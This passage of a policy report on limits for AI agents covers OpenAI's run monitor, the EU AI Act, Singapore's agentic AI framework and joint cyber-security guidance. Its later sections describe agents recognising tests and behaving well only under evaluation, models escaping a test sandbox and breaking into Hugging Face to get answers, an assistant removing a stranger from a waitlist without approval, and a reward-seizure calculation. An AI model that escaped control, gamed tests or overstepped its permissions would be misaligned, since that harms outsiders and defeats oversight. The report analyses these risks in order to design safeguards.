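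OpenAI then restored limited access with a monitor that examines the whole run rather than each action. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be minor. This is encouraging, but OpenAI assessed its own system and published no detection rate.

OpenAI also argues that evaluations should last about as long as the runs people will allow in practice. A company that has tested an agent only in one-hour runs therefore has little basis for letting it work all weekend, even if its token budget would last that long. The company could test the agent for eight hours first, then for a day, and raise the limit only after each test.

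OpenAI's monitor can pause a run and alert the user, who decides whether it was a false alarm and the work should continue. Because the user is also waiting for the result, someone else should make that decision once a run exceeds the length that was tested.

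## AI law and official guidance: dividing the task between developers and deployers

The EU's AI Act, Singapore's framework for AI agents and the joint guidance of six national cyber-security agencies all deal with keeping AI systems under control, but none requires a cumulative limit on an agent. US securities law does require brokers to cap the total that an agent puts at risk in the stock market, but that duty covers only trading.

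AI law divides supervision of a system between the company that supplies it and the company that uses it. This division affects which company would be responsible for a missing limit.

### Two routes to a limit under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's main oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control medical devices. An agent that pays invoices or writes code usually wouldn't count as high-risk, so these duties wouldn't apply to the agent in the payment example.

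The Act defines the "provider" of a system as whoever develops it, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under their own name, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. The provider of an agent may therefore be a different company from the developer of the model. If a software company builds a hiring agent on Claude and sells it to employers, the software company is the provider and each employer is a deployer. An employer that builds its own hiring agent is both the provider and the deployer.

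The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text with this year's amendments, allows two kinds of measure. The provider can build a measure into the system, or it can specify one for the deployer to apply. A cumulative limit could be either:

- The provider of the hiring agent could make the agent stop after 200 rejections until a person has checked a sample of them.
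- The provider could instead tell employers, in the instructions for use, to set a limit of 200 themselves.

The second version is also binding, because deployers must follow the instructions. An employer that raised the limit to 2,000 would break them. But if the instructions require only "an appropriate limit", the employer can choose almost any number. If they don't cover limits, neither article obliges the employer to set one.

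The Act comes closest to describing a hard limit in recital 73 (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*). It calls for "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself", where appropriate. A counter outside the model would fit this description, but Anthropic's task budgets wouldn't, because Claude can exceed them. The wording restricts only the system, so a person could raise the limit every hour without conflicting with it. Recitals also only explain a law and don't create duties of their own.

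Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar that halts it in a safe state. This is less protective than an automatic limit because someone has to press the button. If the hiring agent rejects ten applicants a minute and its overseer is in a meeting for 90 minutes, it can reject 900 people before anyone looks.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the Act generally bars the deployer from acting on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. There are exceptions for policing and border control. The Act doesn't require a second person to confirm a decision to raise a limit, although that would be just as useful.

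### What the deployer must do, and from when

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to monitor the system. If a deployer has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

The deployer must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. These could show how many applicants an agent had rejected, but a company with a yearly limit would need to keep them longer to check the total.

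The Act lets deployers decide how to organise their own staff when carrying out the provider's oversight measures, so it doesn't settle whether the person running an agent may also extend its limit. An employer could let a recruiter do both, even if that recruiter wants to fill a job by Friday and so has a reason to extend the limit.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a law that, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, came into force six days earlier. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives these dates:

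| System | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring agents | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A private employer could therefore buy a hiring agent in November 2027 and use it for years without these duties applying.

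The Omnibus attributes the delay partly to late technical standards. It also adds Article 26 to the list of provisions on which the Commission must issue guidelines, alongside Article 14. The standards and guidelines are probably the best places to mention cumulative limits, because explaining there when a limit counts as adequate oversight would not require changing the law again.

### Singapore's advice to bound the risks in advance

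Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, has written guidance specifically for agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a government announcement, introduced it in January, and IMDA published version 1.5 in May after receiving comments from over 60 organisations. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, whether they built or bought them.

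IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations to bound an agent's risks before they deploy it. According to Inside Privacy's *Singapore issues governance and security guidance for agentic AI*, an organisation should first decide whether the task suits an agent, considering factors such as whether the agent's actions are reversible and how much sensitive data it can reach. The organisation should then restrict the agent to the tools and data it needs.

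These restrictions determine what an agent can do, but not how often. An agent with access to one email account can still send 10,000 emails from it. Rajah & Tann Asia, a network of law firms, lists overwhelming other systems with requests among the risks of agents. Restricting an agent's tools wouldn't prevent this if the agent needs those systems for its work.

The framework also recommends checkpoints where a person must step in. The Star's *Singapore launches framework to safeguard against rogue AI agents* (2026) gives the examples of an agent about to delete data permanently and a delivery agent that picks a route twice as long as its median distance.

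The delivery rule is sensible, but it checks each route separately. Suppose the median route is 8 km and a faulty agent plans 40 deliveries of 15 km each. No route reaches the 16 km that would trigger a review, so nobody reviews any of them, and the vans drive 600 km instead of about 320 km. If the company also required a review once the day's total passed 400 km, the agent would have to stop after 26 deliveries.

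A company that buys an agent may be unable to add a running total if the supplier's software doesn't keep one. The May update to Singapore's framework for agentic AI gives more attention to agents from other companies, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The update also covers automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, which is a reason not to set too many checkpoints.

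Users have a smaller role. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* says that organisations should tell users what the agent can do, what data it can access and what users are responsible for. Knowing that an agent can cancel bookings, for example, helps users prepare. But unlike a bank customer who authorises a payment consent, they don't get a limit that someone else will enforce.

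### Advice from cyber-security agencies

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, is more specific about time. It addresses developers, vendors and operators separately. Its "operators" are the organisations that run agents, which this report calls deployers.

| Recommendation | Main audience | What it leaves open |
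|---|---|---|
| Rate limits that interrupt long-running tasks | Vendors and operators | How often someone may restart the task |
| Expiry timers when one agent delegates to another | Developers and vendors | How much the second agent does before the timer runs out |
| Passwords and keys that expire when the job is complete | Organisations preparing to use agents | What happens if the job never finishes |
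| Constraints that agents can't override | Vendors and operators | Whether people can override them |

An expiry time limits how long an agent can act but not how much it does. If an agent has permission to pay invoices for one hour and makes ten $40 payments a minute, it can spend $24,000 before the permission expires. Expiry at the end of a job is even less reliable for an agent stuck in a loop, because it never finishes the job.

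One of the guidance's scenarios shows why a cumulative limit would help. A small flaw causes several agents to keep replanning and handing unclear tasks to one another, and their tool calls increase until they strain the system. A budget shared by all the agents would stop this even if each call was individually allowed. The guidance recommends limiting agents' use of resources, but its example is a rate limit, which might only slow the loop down.

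Its advice on approvals is also relevant to extensions. Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an agent needs human approval, and agents shouldn't be able to change their own permissions. Under these rules, an agent could ask for a larger budget but couldn't grant itself one. The rules don't prevent an employee from repeatedly granting extensions to an agent they are running.

For US standards, the guidance cites *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020) by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government body, which recommends granting access for one session at a time. This prevents an old permission from lasting indefinitely, but a new session can come with a new allowance, as it does with Coinbase's wallets.

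### What each party knows and what it gains

The AI Act's division between provider and deployer reflects a difference in what each can know. A developer can see how its model behaves for thousands of customers. It might learn that the model starts forgetting instructions after eight hours, which a single deployer might discover only through an accident. It can also build one reliable counter, so that customers don't each have to write their own and risk repeating the fault in Khan's test.

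But the developer doesn't know the task. If it capped every customer's agent at 10,000 emails a day, a newspaper with 50,000 subscribers couldn't send its newsletter, while a dentist with 300 patients would have almost no protection. The developer may also earn more when customers use more tokens. Its evidence is more useful for limits that depend on the model, such as how long an agent may run without a review, than for limits that depend on the customer's business.

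The deployer knows the business and can add up the work of all its agents. The main objection to letting it set the limit is that it keeps the profit from a loose limit while other people may bear some of the harm. Suppose a higher limit would earn a company $50,000 a year and cause $80,000 of expected harm. If the company pays for only $20,000 of that harm, it gains $30,000 by raising the limit, although society as a whole has a net loss of $30,000.

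Making the company pay for all the harm would remove this incentive without requiring a regulator to choose the limit. However, this works only if the company can afford to pay and the victims can trace the harm to its agent. Someone whose application an agent wrongly rejected, for example, may never learn of the error.

Users can sensibly set limits on their own money, as bank customers do with payment consents. But they usually know much less about how an agent might fail, and their limits do little to protect strangers. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes a case in August in which an AI assistant booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and couldn't undo the removal. The other customer had no say in any limit the user might have set.

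Only a rule in the gym's own system could have prevented the removal, because the removal was a single action that cost nothing. If thousands of people sent agents to compete for the same classes, the gym would also need to limit how many changes each person's agent could make.

Regulators can require limits that protect outsiders, and they can apply the same rule to competing firms. Without a common rule, a company with strict limits may lose business to one without them. But a regulator can't work out whether moving a particular database should take two million tokens or 20 million. A number written into law would also go out of date quickly. The AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties for high-risk systems will start to apply at least 40 months later. By then, newer models may do much more work with the same number of tokens.

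Exact limits set by regulators make more sense where the same total would harm outsiders whoever runs the agent, as with automated calls to an emergency line. For most other work, regulators could require the deployer to choose a limit, record the reasons and show that the software enforces it, much as the SEC does with brokers. These requirements would be excessive for a bakery whose agent can spend $50 a month on flour, so regulators would need to exempt small or low-risk uses.

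### The proposal to restrict long-term planning agents

A much stricter position is that developers shouldn't build some agents at all. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) proposes a ban on sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and strict controls on the resources needed to build them. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell co-wrote the paper.

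Their concern starts with reinforcement learning, a training method in which an agent learns to act in ways that earn it more reward. If people can withhold the reward, an agent that maximizes it has an incentive to take control away from them. This incentive is stronger the further ahead the agent plans.

A simple example shows how the planning horizon matters. Suppose an agent earns one unit of reward a day by doing its job. It could instead spend 100 days gaining control of the reward, earning nothing in that time, and then collect two units a day. Over a horizon of *H* days, taking control earns more if

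2(H − 100) > H,

which means that *H* must exceed 200. An agent that plans 30 days ahead would keep doing its job, while one that plans 1,000 days ahead would expect 1,800 units from taking control and only 1,000 from working.

Cohen and colleagues argue that safety tests are unlikely to reveal this danger, because a capable agent may recognise a test and behave well until it ends. They add that a test is itself dangerous if it gives the agent a real chance to escape human control.

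This proposal limits how far ahead an agent plans, whereas a cumulative limit restricts how much it uses or does. An agent that plans only an hour ahead could run for a year and spend $1 million. An agent with a ten-year plan could take the first step by sending one email, well within a budget of 20,000 tokens. If it can read its old notes, it could continue the same plan in the next run with a new budget. A low limit might slow such an agent down, but it wouldn't change the agent's goal.

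One of several reasons to doubt the proposal is that an agent trained with rewards may not try to maximise them. Training might give it habits that worked well in the past, such as running a program's tests before submitting it, without making it pursue reward. The argument for a ban is much weaker if capable agents mostly turn out this way.

The restriction would also be hard to define and enforce. Nobody can reliably measure how far ahead a language model plans, and a company could claim that its agent considers only the current task. Controls on computing power would be easier to check, but they would need regular updates as developers learned to train capable agents with less. A national ban might move the work abroad. Some of the most valuable uses, such as managing a long research project, seem to need long-term planning.

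Events since 2024 have supported part of the argument about testing. The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warns that agents may change their behaviour during evaluations. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an OpenAI test in which models had to solve a set of hacking problems. The models escaped their test environment, partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in other software, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers, to obtain the solution.

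This shows that testing a capable agent can harm outsiders. The models were trying to complete the test they had been given, so it doesn't show that they had long-term plans or wanted to escape human control. OpenAI had also switched off safeguards that normally restrict hacking.

Some researchers have since looked for alternatives to long-term planning agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes AI that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals of its own. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) keeps the agent but changes its training, rewarding each step for its immediate result and for how promising an overseer thinks it is, whatever it later leads to. In the paper's experiments, this discouraged agents from learning tricks that took several steps to produce a reward. Such an agent could work for a long time without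 learning to seek distant rewards, although it might miss good plans that the overseer didn't understand.

After the Hugging Face incident, the Australian Signals Directorate advised organisations to define explicit limits on agents' "autonomous planning and execution", but didn't say what those limits should be. A deployer could limit planning by approving each stage of work before the agent starts it, and limit execution by setting a budget for that stage. For example, if an agent is moving a database, the deployer could give it 500,000 tokens to copy the customer records and require fresh approval before it deletes the originals.
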